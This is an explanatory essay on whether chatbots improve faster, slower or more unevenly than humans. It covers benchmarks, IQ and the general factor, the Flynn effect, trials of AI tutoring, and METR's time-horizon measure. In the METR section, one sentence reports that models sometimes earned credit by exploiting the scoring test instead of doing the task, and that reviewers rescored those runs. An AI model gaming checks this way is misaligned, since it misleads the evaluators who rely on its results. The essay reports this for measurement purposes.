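# Will AI Chatbots Get Smarter Faster, Slower or More Erratically Than Humans?

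## What does it mean for a chatbot to be smarter than a person?

Chatbots are computer programs that converse in ordinary language. The best known are OpenAI's ChatGPT, Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini. People use them to answer questions, draft letters, write computer code and work through problems in mathematics or law. Since ChatGPT appeared in 2022, these companies have released stronger and stronger versions, and researchers and journalists have compared each with human beings. The comparison is hard because chatbots succeed and fail at different tasks than people do.

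Two events in November 2026 illustrate the difficulty. On 20 November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers that generations of mathematicians had failed to prove. Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) quoted him on the division of labour: "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line." The proof runs to 17 million lines of Lean, a programming language in which a computer checks every step. A day later the Lean and Mathlib communities, which maintain the language and its mathematical library, certified the proof as correct in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

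Four days after Alpöge's release, researchers at Google published *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026), a test made up of questions that most people find easy. One task is to look at a picture of coffee mugs and count those at the front with no steam rising from them. Another is to list the colour of the third letter of each word in a picture of a neon sign. The paper reported that several models from different companies got these wrong.

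The contrast needs two qualifications. First, Alpöge's announcement did not name the version of Claude, as International Business Times' *Anthropic Mathematician Claims Claude Helped Prove Riemann Hypothesis* noted, so the proof and the miscounted mugs may come from different models, though ones from the same period. Second, Kelly and colleagues kept a starting question only if at least one of five models got it wrong at least once in four attempts and reviewers judged that a failure would look absurd. Models would presumably make far fewer errors on a random sample of easy questions.

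### How a chatbot is made

A chatbot is built around a language model, a neural network that predicts the next piece of text. A neural network is a very large formula whose internal numbers a computer adjusts by learning from examples. The pieces of text are called tokens, and each is a word or part of a word. Given the words "The capital of France is", the network assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, and a good network puts most of the probability on "Paris". To write a whole answer, the program repeatedly picks a token according to these probabilities, adds it to the text, and runs the network again on the longer text. The choice of token usually involves some chance, so the same question can get different answers.

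The first and broadest stage of training is pretraining. Developers run the network over a very large body of text, which includes Wikipedia, news stories and computer programs, according to a 2026 article in The Indian Express. After each guess, an algorithm adjusts the network's internal numbers slightly to make the token that came next more probable. The network learns whatever improves its guesses, without anyone entering facts or rules of grammar. Its average error on text it has not seen is called the pretraining loss, and lower is better. One drawback of training on this text is that the internet contains comparatively little about what happens in the physical world.

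Further training turns the raw predictor into a model that can hold a conversation. Developers then add reinforcement learning, in which the model tries tasks and an algorithm adjusts it towards the answers that earned a reward. After thousands of mathematics problems, for example, the model becomes more likely to use methods that tend to reach the right result. Reinforcement learning works most easily on verifiable tasks, whose results a computer can check, such as a proof or a program that comes with tests. It also made reasoning models possible, which write out intermediate steps before they answer. The first came out in September 2024.

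Many chatbots can also use tools such as a web browser or a code editor. A model that acts over many steps with such tools is called an agent. Frontier models are the most capable models at a given date. Most comparisons with people concern these models, with or without tools.

### Smarter than whom?

Researchers compare models on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule. Some benchmarks reuse human exams, such as the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the world's best secondary-school students, where systems from Google and OpenAI each solved five of the six problems in 2025. Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, calls a benchmark saturated once the best models score above 90 percent, because their scores are then too close together to distinguish the models. Researchers replace it with a harder one, but scores on the two tests can't be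 compared directly. To get around this, the research group Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. On its scale, the 2024 model Claude 3.5 Sonnet is at 130 and the 2025 model GPT-5 is at 150.

To compare a model with people, a benchmark also needs a human baseline, which is the measured performance of a stated group of people on the same tasks. The choice of group can reverse the result. GPQA Diamond is a set of very hard four-option questions in biology, physics and chemistry. Experts in the subject get about 81 percent right, and skilled people from other fields get about 22 percent, slightly worse than guessing. A model that scored 60 percent would be well ahead of an educated adult and well behind a specialist. The best models now beat both groups. The ordinary adult wins on the mugs and the neon sign. On the Riemann hypothesis, the comparison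 is with everyone who had tried since 1859, although the winner there was a pair, since Alpöge steered the work towards a promising approach before Claude pulled ahead.

Comparing a chatbot with a person raises the question of whether the person may use a chatbot too. In *SlackBench* (2026), a benchmark of tasks from collaborative software projects, three researchers who were free to use AI coding tools averaged 84.5 percent, ahead of most frontier agents. With only three people, the 95 percent confidence interval runs from 77 to 92 percent. *AppSci-Bench* (2026) comes closer to isolating what the person adds, because the agent and the people's AI assistant both ran on Claude Opus 4.8. Two people attempted each task, with a soft limit of four hours. Neither side was consistently ahead. The agent trailed the better of the two people on most tasks, but that comparison favours the humans because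 it sets the better of two human attempts against the average of three attempts by the agent.

Human baselines are often weaker than either of these. Wei, Paskov and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, argued that they need much more rigour and openness to support meaningful comparisons. *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales* (2026) reports that samples are typically small, drawn from whoever was easy to recruit, such as graduate students and collaborators, and presented without an estimate of uncertainty. It proposes placing a model within the whole distribution of human performance on each skill, instead of using a single figure for "the average person" or "the expert".

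### Why one number works for people

Measuring a person's intelligence with a single score makes some sense. In 1904 the psychologist Charles Spearman observed that people's scores on very different mental tests are correlated. Someone who does well on vocabulary tends to do better than average on arithmetic and shape puzzles. The correlation is far from perfect, but it is almost always positive and has held up across many sets of tests and many populations.

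Psychologists summarise the pattern as a general factor, or *g*. They use the correlations between every pair of tests to find the weighted sum of scores that captures as much of the variation between people as possible. According to Krakauer, that sum typically accounts for 40 to 60 percent of the variation across a set of tests. Versions of *g* calculated from test sets that different psychologists put together independently correlate above 0.95, so the choice of tests hardly matters. The factor, which an IQ score in effect estimates, also predicts school attainment, job performance and health.

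Psychologists still disagree about why these correlations exist. Spearman attributed them to a kind of mental energy that every test draws on. His critics replied that each test may sample from a large pool of small processes, so that any two tests overlap, or that separate abilities help one another grow in childhood. On the critics' accounts, *g* is a real summary of the correlations but causes nothing. Whichever account is right, *g* is still useful for prediction. A stranger who can solve olympiad problems can very probably count mugs, and schools and employers make similar inferences whenever they judge a person by an exam.

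### Why the same number can mislead about a chatbot

Models' scores on different tests also correlate, more strongly than people's do. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) describes earlier work by Ilić and Gignac in which a general factor explained 65.6 percent of the variation in benchmark results. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) put the figure at 75 percent, for 156 models on ten benchmarks, and Krakauer put it at 90 percent, for 19 models on five. These correlations alone don't show that chatbots have a *g*, and therefore an IQ.

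Correlations between models' test scores depend partly on which models are compared. Psychologists sample people from a population and compare them with others of their own age. If children aged four to sixteen were tested together, any two skills would correlate very highly, simply because the older children do everything better. Comparing models from several years creates the same problem. Krakauer adds that models learn from much the same text and that companies aim their training at known benchmarks, either of which could make scores rise together without any shared underlying ability. When he compared only models from the same period, the general factor explained 92 percent of the variation for those released between March 2023 and March 2024, and 64 percent for those released from September 2024, when reasoning models arrived. The later group has only four models, so this difference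 is tentative evidence at best.

Even with perfect data, correlations would show only how test-takers differ from one another, not which tasks all of them find hard. Suppose every model did worse at counting mugs than at number theory, and better models did better at both. The two scores could be perfectly correlated, yet a model's skill at number theory would still not show that it could count mugs, as it would for a person. Something similar has happened in real tests, where most people score nearly full marks on certain abstract puzzles and close to chance on GPQA, while many models have done the reverse. No single scale can rank people against models correctly on both. An IQ of 130 places a person above about 98 percent of people of the same age, and because human abilities are correlated, it also supports fair guesses about skills the test left out. A chatbot with the same raw score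 would rank equally high on that test, but its score wouldn't support the same guesses about other skills.

Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, made the broader case against giving human tests to machines in a keynote at NeurIPS 2025, a large AI conference, and in the essay *On Evaluating Cognitive Capabilities in Machines (and Other "Alien" Intelligences)*. In 2026 she published an article in *AI Magazine* on six principles for such evaluations. Her central term is construct validity, the degree to which a test measures the ability it is supposed to measure. A medical licensing exam may have construct validity for people, because a person who passes usually understands medicine, but a model may pass because the same or similar questions were in its training text, or because it found an unintended shortcut.

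Her cautionary example is Clever Hans, a German horse that seemed to do arithmetic by tapping a hoof. An official inquiry in 1904 judged the ability genuine. The psychologist Oscar Pfungst then varied the conditions and found that Hans was reading the questioner's face, and failed whenever the questioner did not know the answer or stood out of sight.

Mitchell's experiments follow Pfungst's method. An earlier study found GPT-3, an OpenAI model from 2020, roughly as good as people at analogies between strings of letters, such as working out what *pqrs* should become if *abc* becomes *abd*. When Mitchell and Martha Lewis reordered the alphabet or replaced its letters with symbols, people did about as well as before, but the GPT models did much worse. In a later study, her group gave simple grid puzzles to people and to three reasoning models and asked them to state the rule behind each answer.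 When the answer was right, people gave the intended rule about 90 percent of the time and the models about 70 percent. In one puzzle, a model based its rule on the arbitrary code numbers that stood for colours.

These models are now old, and current ones may well pass both tests. Her argument does not depend on their failing, since it concerns what we can infer from a correct answer. It can also favour the chatbots. When given the grids as pictures, the models sometimes stated the right rule but failed to apply it because they misjudged the size of the grid, so their scores alone would have understated their reasoning.

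Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* gives the best reason to take general scores seriously. Across benchmarks in mathematics, coding, science and computer use, one "general capability" dimension accounts for about half of the variation between models, and models that rate higher on it tend to score higher on every benchmark. A model's overall score is therefore a fairly good guide to how it will rank on a particular benchmark. In a separate Epoch AI analysis, the median rank correlation was 0.73 between benchmarks and 0.68 between benchmarks from different categories, though Epoch AI acknowledges that including models released over a wide span of time raises these figures.

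It is unclear why chatbots' scores on different benchmarks rise together. In what Epoch AI calls the "deep" world, one underlying ability drives all the scores, and raising it improves everything, including skills that nobody has tested. In the "contingent" world, abilities are separate, and scores rise together because companies pay to improve each one. The benchmark data would look almost the same in both. Epoch AI found slight evidence for the contingent world in a second, weaker dimension of the data, on which Claude models stood out as good at agent tasks and less good at vision and advanced mathematics, apparently because Anthropic had concentrated on agent tasks. If the contingent explanation is right, Mitchell's caution applies fully to any task the companies have not worked on. A general score would then be a fair guide to which of two chatbots is stronger, but would not reliably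 show whether either is smarter than a person at a task outside the benchmarks.

### Level, speed and evenness

"Smarter" in everyday talk runs together three claims that need different evidence.

Level refers to whether a chatbot is better now than a specified group of people at a specified task. Every comparison so far in this section has been about level.

Someone can improve faster than another person and still know less, as a ten-year-old does compared with her mother. A chatbot could likewise improve faster than an expert while knowing less, or more slowly while knowing more. Speed is also harder to measure than level, because it needs a scale with equal steps. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* illustrates the problem with a school test, where scoring six out of ten against someone else's four does not make a person 50 percent better at mathematics.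 The Epoch Capabilities Index has the same weakness as IQ, where the step from 85 to 100 need not equal the step from 115 to 130, because the statistical model behind the scale sets the size of the steps. "Twice as fast" means little unless the unit has a meaning outside the test, such as the hours a skilled person would need for the same work.

Evenness concerns how much ability varies, both across tasks and across repeated attempts at the same task. Researchers call variation across tasks jaggedness. The phrase "jagged intelligence" comes from Andrej Karpathy, a founding researcher at OpenAI, who in 2024 contrasted it with the way human abilities improve together from birth to adulthood. Variation across repeated attempts is a matter of reliability. An average score doesn't show either kind of variation. For example, two chatbots could each get 90 percent on a test, one by always failing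 the same tenth of the questions and the other by having a one in ten chance of failing any question. Users can learn to avoid the questions the first chatbot fails, but they have to check all of the second chatbot's answers.

A system can score badly on one of these counts and well on another. The miscounted mugs are evidence of unevenness, but the models that miscounted them were improving quickly on the same test. Google's *We’re launching Humanity’s First Exam and a Kaggle hackathon* (2026) reported significant progress by frontier models over the preceding six months.

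## How fast do people get smarter?

Google says frontier models made significant progress in six months on the test with the coffee mugs. In the same time, a seven-year-old learns a good deal, while an adult's reasoning ability barely changes. The average ability of a population changes so slowly that psychologists need decades of test results to detect the change.

### From childhood to expertise

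An IQ score doesn't show how much a child's ability has grown, because it compares the child with others of the same age. A child who stays average scores 100 at both six and sixteen, despite being able to answer far more questions at sixteen. Psychologists distinguish fluid tests, which require reasoning and almost no prior knowledge, from crystallized tests, which draw on knowledge such as vocabulary. The number of questions people can answer on fluid tests rises steeply through childhood, levels off around the end of the teens and slowly declines in adulthood. On crystallized tests, it can keep rising into a person's sixties.

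Schooling accounts for part of this growth. Children who score well tend to stay in education longer, so researchers can't measure the effect of schooling just by comparing people who had more of it with people who had less. *How much does education improve intelligence?* (Ritchie and Tucker-Drob, 2018) pooled 28 studies that accounted for this, with more than 600,000 participants in total. An extra year of education added 3.4 IQ points on average, but the estimate ranged from about 1 to 5 depending on the method.

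The highest figure, 5.2 points, comes from comparing children born just before and just after the cut-off date for starting school, who are almost the same age but a full school year apart. In an Israeli study of this kind, a year of school raised scores about twice as much as a year of age. Reforms that made children stay in school longer raised scores by 2.1 points for each extra year. The lowest figure, 1.2 points, comes from following people who had similar scores when young and then spent different lengths of time in education.

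The 5.2-point estimate is a poor guide to adult ability, because nobody had followed those children into adulthood and nearly half of their tests covered subjects taught at school. The 1.2-point estimate is probably too high, because a childhood test measures ability imperfectly and some of the original difference between early and late leavers remains after the adjustment. *A formal model accounting for measurement reliability shows attenuated effect* (Eriksson, Sorjonen and colleagues, 2024) corrects for this in British data that the meta-analysis had used, which reduces the gain from a year of higher education to 0.4 points, although it had to treat a short numeracy test as a measure of adult intelligence. The reforms give the firmest estimate, at least for pupils who would otherwise have left as soon as the law allowed. A gain of two IQ points would move an average person up by about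 five places in a hundred. It isn't known whether the gains from successive years add up.

People can improve particular skills much more than their general ability, but it takes years. An American doctor spends four years at college, four at medical school and at least three more in hospital training before practising independently. Chess prodigies who become grandmasters at twelve or thirteen have usually played since they were about five. Beginners improve from week to week, but an expert may work for a year to make a gain that an outsider wouldn't notice. Expertise is also narrow, since skilled people do no better than guessing on GPQA questions outside their own field.

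### From one generation to the next

In the twentieth century each generation did better on IQ tests than the one before. Test makers set the average at 100 for a sample of the public, and new samples tested years later averaged above 100 on the old scale. Psychologists call this the Flynn effect, after James Flynn, who documented it in the 1980s. In *One Century of Global IQ Gains*, Pietschnig and Voracek (2015) combined results from almost four million people in 31 countries and estimated that scores rose 2.8 points per decade between 1909 and 2013, with gains of 4.1 points on fluid tests and 2.1 on crystallized ones.

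Over the whole period the gain comes to nearly 30 points. Taken literally, this means an average person in 1909 would score about 70 by today's standard, low enough for a psychologist to consider a diagnosis of intellectual disability. That is hard to believe of people who ran farms, railways and parliaments, so the scores must partly reflect something narrower than general intelligence, such as familiarity with abstract puzzles. More detailed data support this. *To g or Not to g?* found that American children's gains on individual subtests between 1957 and 1999 were unrelated to how strongly each subtest reflects general ability. *Increasing IQ Test Scores and Decreasing g* found that Austrian scores rose between 2005 and 2018 while the correlations between different abilities weakened.

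The rise was never steady, and it has slowed. Fluid scores climbed by 0.93 points a year between 1924 and 1935 but by 0.22 a year after 1985, and crystallized scores almost stopped rising after 1987. *The secular trend of intelligence test scores* cites a review that found scores had started to fall in seven European countries. *Measurement-Invariant Fluid Anti-Flynn Effects in Population—Representative German Student Samples (2012–2022)* reports the steepest recent fall among these sources, with students' scores on a test of reasoning with figures dropping about five IQ points in a decade. Most of the drop came before 2018, so pandemic school closures can't be the main cause.

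The best evidence on causes comes from Norway, where the army tested nearly every young man. Average scores rose for men born from 1962 to 1975 and then fell for those born up to 1991. Some researchers feared that less able parents were having more children. Bratsberg (2019), in *Norwegian IQ scores are falling*, describes how he and Ole Rogeberg tested this by comparing full brothers. Younger brothers don't inherit worse genes than older ones, so a genetic decline would appear between families but not within them. Scores also fell within families, though in a simple analysis they fell less than across families. The two declines matched only in a fuller analysis that accounted for, among other things, men with missing scores, who tended to have low-scoring brothers. Bratsberg concludes that the causes are environmental but does not know what they are.

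The test itself may be one of them. Wahlkrantz and Melin (2026), in *Cognitive Testing Practices for Basic Military Training in the Nordic Countries*, point out that Norway's test has changed little since 1954, apart from revisions to its arithmetic section. That section became multiple-choice in the 1990s, the decade when men born around 1975 took the test. Comparing brothers can't separate a real decline from a test that suits young men less well each year, because the younger brother always takes it later.

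Explanations of the earlier rise include better nutrition, medical care and schooling. Pietschnig and Voracek doubt that schooling was the main cause, because it should have raised knowledge more than reasoning, but reasoning rose more. They favour the idea that people who grow up in safer and healthier conditions mature more slowly and put more into developing their minds. If so, gains should shrink as conditions stop improving, which fits the slowdown but not a fall.

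### What humanity accumulates

Genes change too slowly to explain recent gains in what people know and can do. Our species is about 300,000 years old, but writing is only about 5,000 years old, or some two hundred generations. A Sumerian baby raised in a modern city would presumably grow up much like her classmates. People now have more to learn and more tools to think with. Isaac Newton and Gottfried Leibniz each spent years working out calculus in the seventeenth century, and students now learn it in a few terms. They don't need to be cleverer than Newton, because teachers and textbooks have preserved what he found and developed better ways to explain it.

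Accumulated knowledge is easy to mistake for growing brainpower. Pietschnig and Voracek note that researchers have cited the falling age of top chess players and the growing number of scientific papers and patents as signs of rising intelligence. But young chess players now train with databases of old games and programs stronger than any human, and there are far more scientists than there used to be. Humanity can therefore advance quickly even if individual intelligence barely changes.

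Every child has to start learning from nothing. A surgeon's skill is lost when she retires, and a scientist may be thirty before she has learned what others in her field already know. A language model gets much of the written record in pretraining, and once one copy has a skill, all the others have it too. Chatbots therefore improve quickly in large part because people slowly accumulated the knowledge in their training text.

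### Why one person's abilities rise together

Children improve at most things at once, partly because their brains are growing. Attention, memory and mental speed all increase with age, and almost every task uses them. Children also practice many skills together in daily life, since they have to see, move, talk and deal with other people. School teaches many subjects at the same time, and learning one skill helps with others. A child who learns to read can learn history from books, and *Education and Cognitive Functioning Across the Life Span* suggests that knowledge may improve reasoning by supplying better strategies.

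In 2024, Andrej Karpathy contrasted this pattern with the jagged intelligence of chatbots. He wrote that many abilities in the human brain "are all highly correlated and improve linearly all together, from birth to adulthood." With chatbots, The Indian Express quotes him as saying, some things work extremely well by human standards while others fail catastrophically, "and it's not always obvious which is which." Children don't grow up with such narrow training, but a company can train a model on thousands of mathematics problems without giving it any practice at crossing a room.

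Karpathy is right about the broad pattern, but "linearly" oversimplifies it. Children's growth slows in the teens, and reasoning and vocabulary diverge in adulthood. Change across generations appears even less uniform. *Domain-specific patterns of the Flynn effect*, a conference paper that pools more than 3,000 score changes up to 2025, found some abilities rising by 0.30 points a year and others falling by 0.11, though it cautions that changes in the tests make such trends hard to interpret.

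### What people still do better as learners

People learn from far less material than models do. A small child who has seen two or three giraffes will recognise the next one, even in a cartoon. By early adolescence a child has heard roughly a hundred million words, while developers pretrain frontier models on trillions of tokens, at least ten thousand times as much. The comparison is a little unfair to the models, because children also learn by seeing, touching and acting, and evolution has prepared their brains for learning. Models also learn a much wider range of things, such as tax law and forty languages.

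New situations give a more direct test. In 2026 François Chollet, an AI researcher, released ARC-AGI-3, a set of hundreds of game-like puzzles that come without instructions, so players have to work out the rules and the goal. An untrained person of average ability can solve them all. When the ARC Prize, the non-profit that runs the test, tried the puzzles on the leading AI systems in early 2026, none mastered a single one. However, models improved rapidly on earlier versions of the test once companies worked on them.

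People also keep what they learn. A chatbot can pick up a new rule from a few examples within a conversation, but the conversation normally leaves its neural network unchanged. Some products save notes for the model to read next time, which helps it recall facts but is a clumsy way to learn a skill. Retraining the network on new material can damage abilities it already had. People forget a lot, but Ritchie and Tucker-Drob still detected the effect of extra schooling in people over seventy. A new employee is usually more useful after six months in the job, whereas a chatbot improves mainly when its maker releases another version.

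### Do chatbots make people learn faster?

Chatbots could speed up human learning by giving every pupil a patient tutor, or slow it by doing the work that pupils learn from. Published summaries of the research, most of which report large benefits, are unreliable. *The Research on AI in Education Is a Mess* (Sawchuk, 2026) describes how Patrick O'Neill of Ivy Tech Community College audited 14 such summaries and found that every one failed basic standards. One had pooled studies of physical education in primary schools with studies of simulations for medical students.

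In November 2026, Walker, Fesler and colleagues at Stanford University published a more careful review. They judged only 52 of the 1,686 papers in their collection able to show cause and effect. Pupils tended to learn more when they used AI to explain material or guide practice than when they had it do the work for them, but neither use helped consistently. Education Week's *Is AI Good or Bad for Learning?* (2026) reports that only 10 of the 52 studies took place in American schools.

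The strongest evidence of a gain comes from a trial in Sierra Leone. For eight weeks, teachers of 1,423 pupils aged about 12 to 14 used a tutoring mode of Google's Gemini in half of their mathematics lessons. Pupils worked in pairs towards goals the teacher had set. Scores rose by 0.258 standard deviations compared with ordinary teaching, enough to move an average pupil to about the 60th percentile. Stronger pupils gained more. Google's team helped run the trial.

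The strongest evidence of a loss in learning is a trial reported in Straight Arrow's *Is AI helping students learn*. About 1,000 secondary pupils in Turkey practised mathematics with a textbook alone, with an ordinary chatbot built on GPT-4, or with a version that gave hints and withheld answers. The ordinary chatbot raised practice scores by 48 percent and the hinting version by 127 percent. In an exam without AI, pupils who had used the ordinary chatbot scored 17 percent lower than the textbook group, and those who had used the hinting version scored about the same.

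An American trial with 6,997 pupils found no overall gain from adding an AI tutor to a mathematics program. Many of the trials used models that are now old, and none shows whether gains last for years. There is no good evidence yet that chatbots have changed how fast people's own abilities grow. They have changed what people can do when using one, and pupils easily confuse the two. In a trial in England, pupils preferred studying with a chatbot and thought it more helpful, but remembered less than those who took notes.

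### Which human rate to compare with

An employer deciding whether to train a beginner or wait for a better chatbot should consider how fast individuals learn. Basic competence takes months, and expertise often takes a decade. When predicting when chatbots will overtake adults at a task, researchers can treat adult ability as nearly constant. At the Flynn effect's average pace, people would have gained about one IQ point since ChatGPT appeared in 2022, and in some countries they may have lost one. Researchers can therefore measure a human baseline once and reuse it for several years, unless the people tested are allowed AI tools, in which case the baseline rises as the tools improve.

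Successive chatbots are more like human generations than a growing child, because a released model is replaced by a newly trained one. The generational rate is the slowest of the human rates. Judging whether AI will advance science faster than people do requires comparing it with how fast humanity accumulates knowledge. That pace has no agreed unit, and people working with chatbots now contribute to it.

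## How fast have chatbots improved so far?

Researchers measure chatbots' progress in several units, three of which appear often in news stories and company announcements. METR, a non-profit research organisation in Berkeley, California, measures the length of the tasks a model can complete. Epoch AI publishes the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). Arena, a website, asks visitors which of two chatbots gave the better answer and turns their votes into ratings. Only METR's unit is defined by human performance, since it expresses a model's ability in hours of skilled human work.

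### How METR measures a time horizon

METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) publishes a chart of AI models' time horizons. A model's time horizon is the length of task it can complete at a stated success rate, usually 50 percent, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. Ziegler, Barnes and Chan (2025) introduced the measure because it was unclear what a benchmark score meant in the real world. The Indian Express' *How do you measure an AI boom?* describes researchers and investors poring over the chart, and AI companies competing to top it.

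METR starts by collecting tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The easiest, such as completing a single word of code, take a person a few seconds, while others take hours or days. Marcus, in *The latest AI scaling graph*, describes one of the hardest, which is to write a program that matches payments from different time zones and in different currencies without counting any twice. Its specification is 3,000 words long, and human experts needed 23 hours and 37 minutes on average. Every task comes with an automated test of whether the attempt succeeded.

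METR then pays people to do the tasks as quickly as they can, with the same instructions and tools as the AI. These professionals have about five years of experience on average, and most are from leading universities. METR discards failed attempts and takes the geometric mean of the remaining times, which gives less weight to very slow workers than an ordinary average does. If one person takes an hour and another takes four, the geometric mean is two hours and the ordinary average is two and a half. Where METR has no reliable timings, it uses expert estimates or the times that testers took when checking the task.

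Next, the model attempts each task six times, using software that lets it write and run code. Reviewers look for runs in which the model got credit by exploiting the scoring test instead of doing the task, and rescore them.

The last step is to fit a curve that predicts the model's chance of success from the human time. The curve is logistic, an S-shape that runs between 0 and 1:

*p*(*t*) = σ(*k*(ln *H* − ln *t*)), where σ(*x*) = 1/(1 + e^(−*x*))

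Here *t* is the time a person needs, *H* is the 50 percent horizon and *k* sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *H*, the bracket is zero and σ(0) is one half. The formula uses logarithms because an extra hour matters far more for a ten-minute task than for a twenty-hour one. The same curve gives an 80 percent horizon of *H* divided by 4^(1/*k*).

The time horizon of Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic released in November 2025, depends heavily on the success rate used to measure it. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* reported a horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes at 50 percent and only 27 minutes at 80 percent. These figures imply that *k* is about 0.58, so each doubling of the time a task takes a human cuts the model's odds of success by about a third. The curve gives the model a 71 percent chance on a one-hour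 task and a 40 percent chance on a ten-hour one, so success declines gradually as tasks get longer, with no sharp drop at the horizon.

The 27 minutes was no better than older models had managed, but the formula may be partly responsible. METR (2026), a January reply to critics by one of the measure's main authors, explains that the curve has only two adjustable numbers, so it can't fit short and long tasks separately. When a model starts to succeed at a few very long tasks, the whole curve flattens, and its 80 percent point can fall even though the model has got no worse at anything. Nobody has measured a 99 percent horizon, which would take around 300 highly varied tasks of each length, almost none of them faulty.

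A time horizon in METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* measures the difficulty of tasks by how long they take people, though people often mistake it for how long a model can work unattended. The model is usually several times faster than a person on tasks it completes. A thousand one-hour maths problems don't add up to a thousand-hour task, because a thousand people could split them up. A model with a two-hour horizon also doesn't have an even chance on every two-hour task. GPT-5's horizon was about 2 hours 17 minutes on METR's first set of tasks. Of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. The human times are those of newcomers, so someone who already knows the project would finish sooner.

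### From two seconds to 27 hours

In *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, Lee (2026) traces model time horizons from two seconds for GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019, to about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6. For the models in between, the best figures come from Time Horizon 1.1, METR's January 2026 revision, which used 228 tasks instead of the original 170. METR did not retest the three oldest models, so their figures come from the first version.

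| Model | Release | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | February 2019 | 2 seconds | – |
| GPT-3 | May 2020 | 9 seconds | – |
| GPT-3.5 | March 2022 | 36 seconds | – |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 1 hour | 32 minutes to 1 hour 46 minutes |
| o3 | April 2025 | 2 hours | 1 hour 14 minutes to 3 hours 21 minutes |
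| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 hours 34 minutes | 2 to 8 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5 hours 20 minutes | 2 hours 50 minutes to 12 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 hours | 5 to 66 hours |

Time horizons at an 80 percent success rate are much shorter but have also grown. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* gives a horizon of about four hours for Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model from early 2026.

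On a chart with a logarithmic scale, these points lie close to a straight line, so the horizon has grown by a roughly constant percentage each month. The slope gives the doubling time, which Ziegler and colleagues put at about seven months since 2019. An exponential curve fitted their data much better than a straight-line increase or a hyperbola, which rises to infinity at a definite date. Time Horizon 1.1 gives a similar doubling time, 196 days, for the whole period. This falls to 131 days if the line starts in 2023 and to 89 if it starts in 2024, which suggests that growth has sped up.

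The choice of tasks accounts for some of that difference. On the older set, the doubling time since 2023 was 165 days. Switching to the new set, which METR considered an improvement, shortened it by about a fifth with no change in the models. The estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35 and 57 percent, while GPT-5's rose by 55 percent, so the line between them got steeper. METR thinks the new tasks probably come from a slightly different range of difficulty.

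By May 2026 the models had outgrown the new set as well, and METR warned that any figure above 16 hours was unreliable. Measuring the models reliably required longer tasks. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports results on a newer, harder set, on which the best public models reach horizons of up to 27 hours, more than three working days for a skilled person. The paper estimates that horizons are doubling about every 3.6 months.

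Two points give a rough check on this estimate. The best horizon was about one hour in March 2025 and 27 hours in November 2026. That is about 4.75 doublings in 20 months, or one every 4.2 months.

This comes out slower than METR's 3.6 months partly because METR dates each model by its release, whereas March and November are when the reports appeared. If the 27-hour model came out three months before the report, the same calculation over 17 months gives 3.6 months. Using only two points also makes the result sensitive to an error in either one. The original paper estimated Claude 3.7 Sonnet's horizon at 50 minutes, which would give a doubling time of 4.0 months. If the latest model's true horizon were half the reported one, the result would be 5.3 months, and if it were double, 3.5 months. METR fits a line through many models, so errors in individual models partly cancel out, but an error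 shared by all the long tasks would remain. A doubling time of around four months since early 2025 is a fair reading of both calculations. At that pace, horizons become about eight times longer each year.

### Are the tasks too tidy?

Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, thinks the chart shows almost nothing about whether AI will replace large numbers of workers. He objects, among other things, that the tasks are contrived, and cites METR's own list of how they differ from real work. A computer scores every task, so none calls for much judgement about what a good result is. None involves cooperating or competing with anyone. Few require careful use of a scarce resource or involve heavy penalties for mistakes. *The “Length” of “Horizons”* makes a similar objection and adds that none of the tasks requires a new idea.

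METR accepts most of this. Its original paper found that agents did worse on messier tasks, and a later study found that their performance dropped substantially when METR judged the work as a whole instead of relying on automatic tests. Tidy tasks may also overstate the models' abilities, because companies can use similar ones for reinforcement learning. METR noted in January that avoiding this would mean writing more realistic tasks than the AI companies themselves use, which is hard.

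OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that in October 2026 agents completed 46 percent of the company's research tasks that would take a person two to four hours. That is well below what a 27-hour horizon would suggest, so a horizon of that length does not mean that an employer can hand an agent three days of work.

It is less clear that tidy tasks distort the measured speed of improvement. If models were always eight times worse on messy work, every horizon would shrink to an eighth and the doubling time would stay the same. The trend would be misleading only if the gap changed, and Naam argues, using internal data from OpenAI and Google, that the gap is widening. METR has begun to test less tidy work. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes an exercise in which models designed new tests for AI systems,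 none of which METR's staff considered useful. In another exercise, models were worse than people at grading philosophical arguments.

### Are the human times right?

Witkin also objects that METR timed a very small and unrepresentative group of people. METR concedes in its January note that many tasks have few human timings, some have none, and top engineers such as those at AI companies would be faster than its contractors. It also thinks its times are probably too long for a professional who already knows the project. Both points mean that the horizons overstate what models can do compared with an experienced insider.

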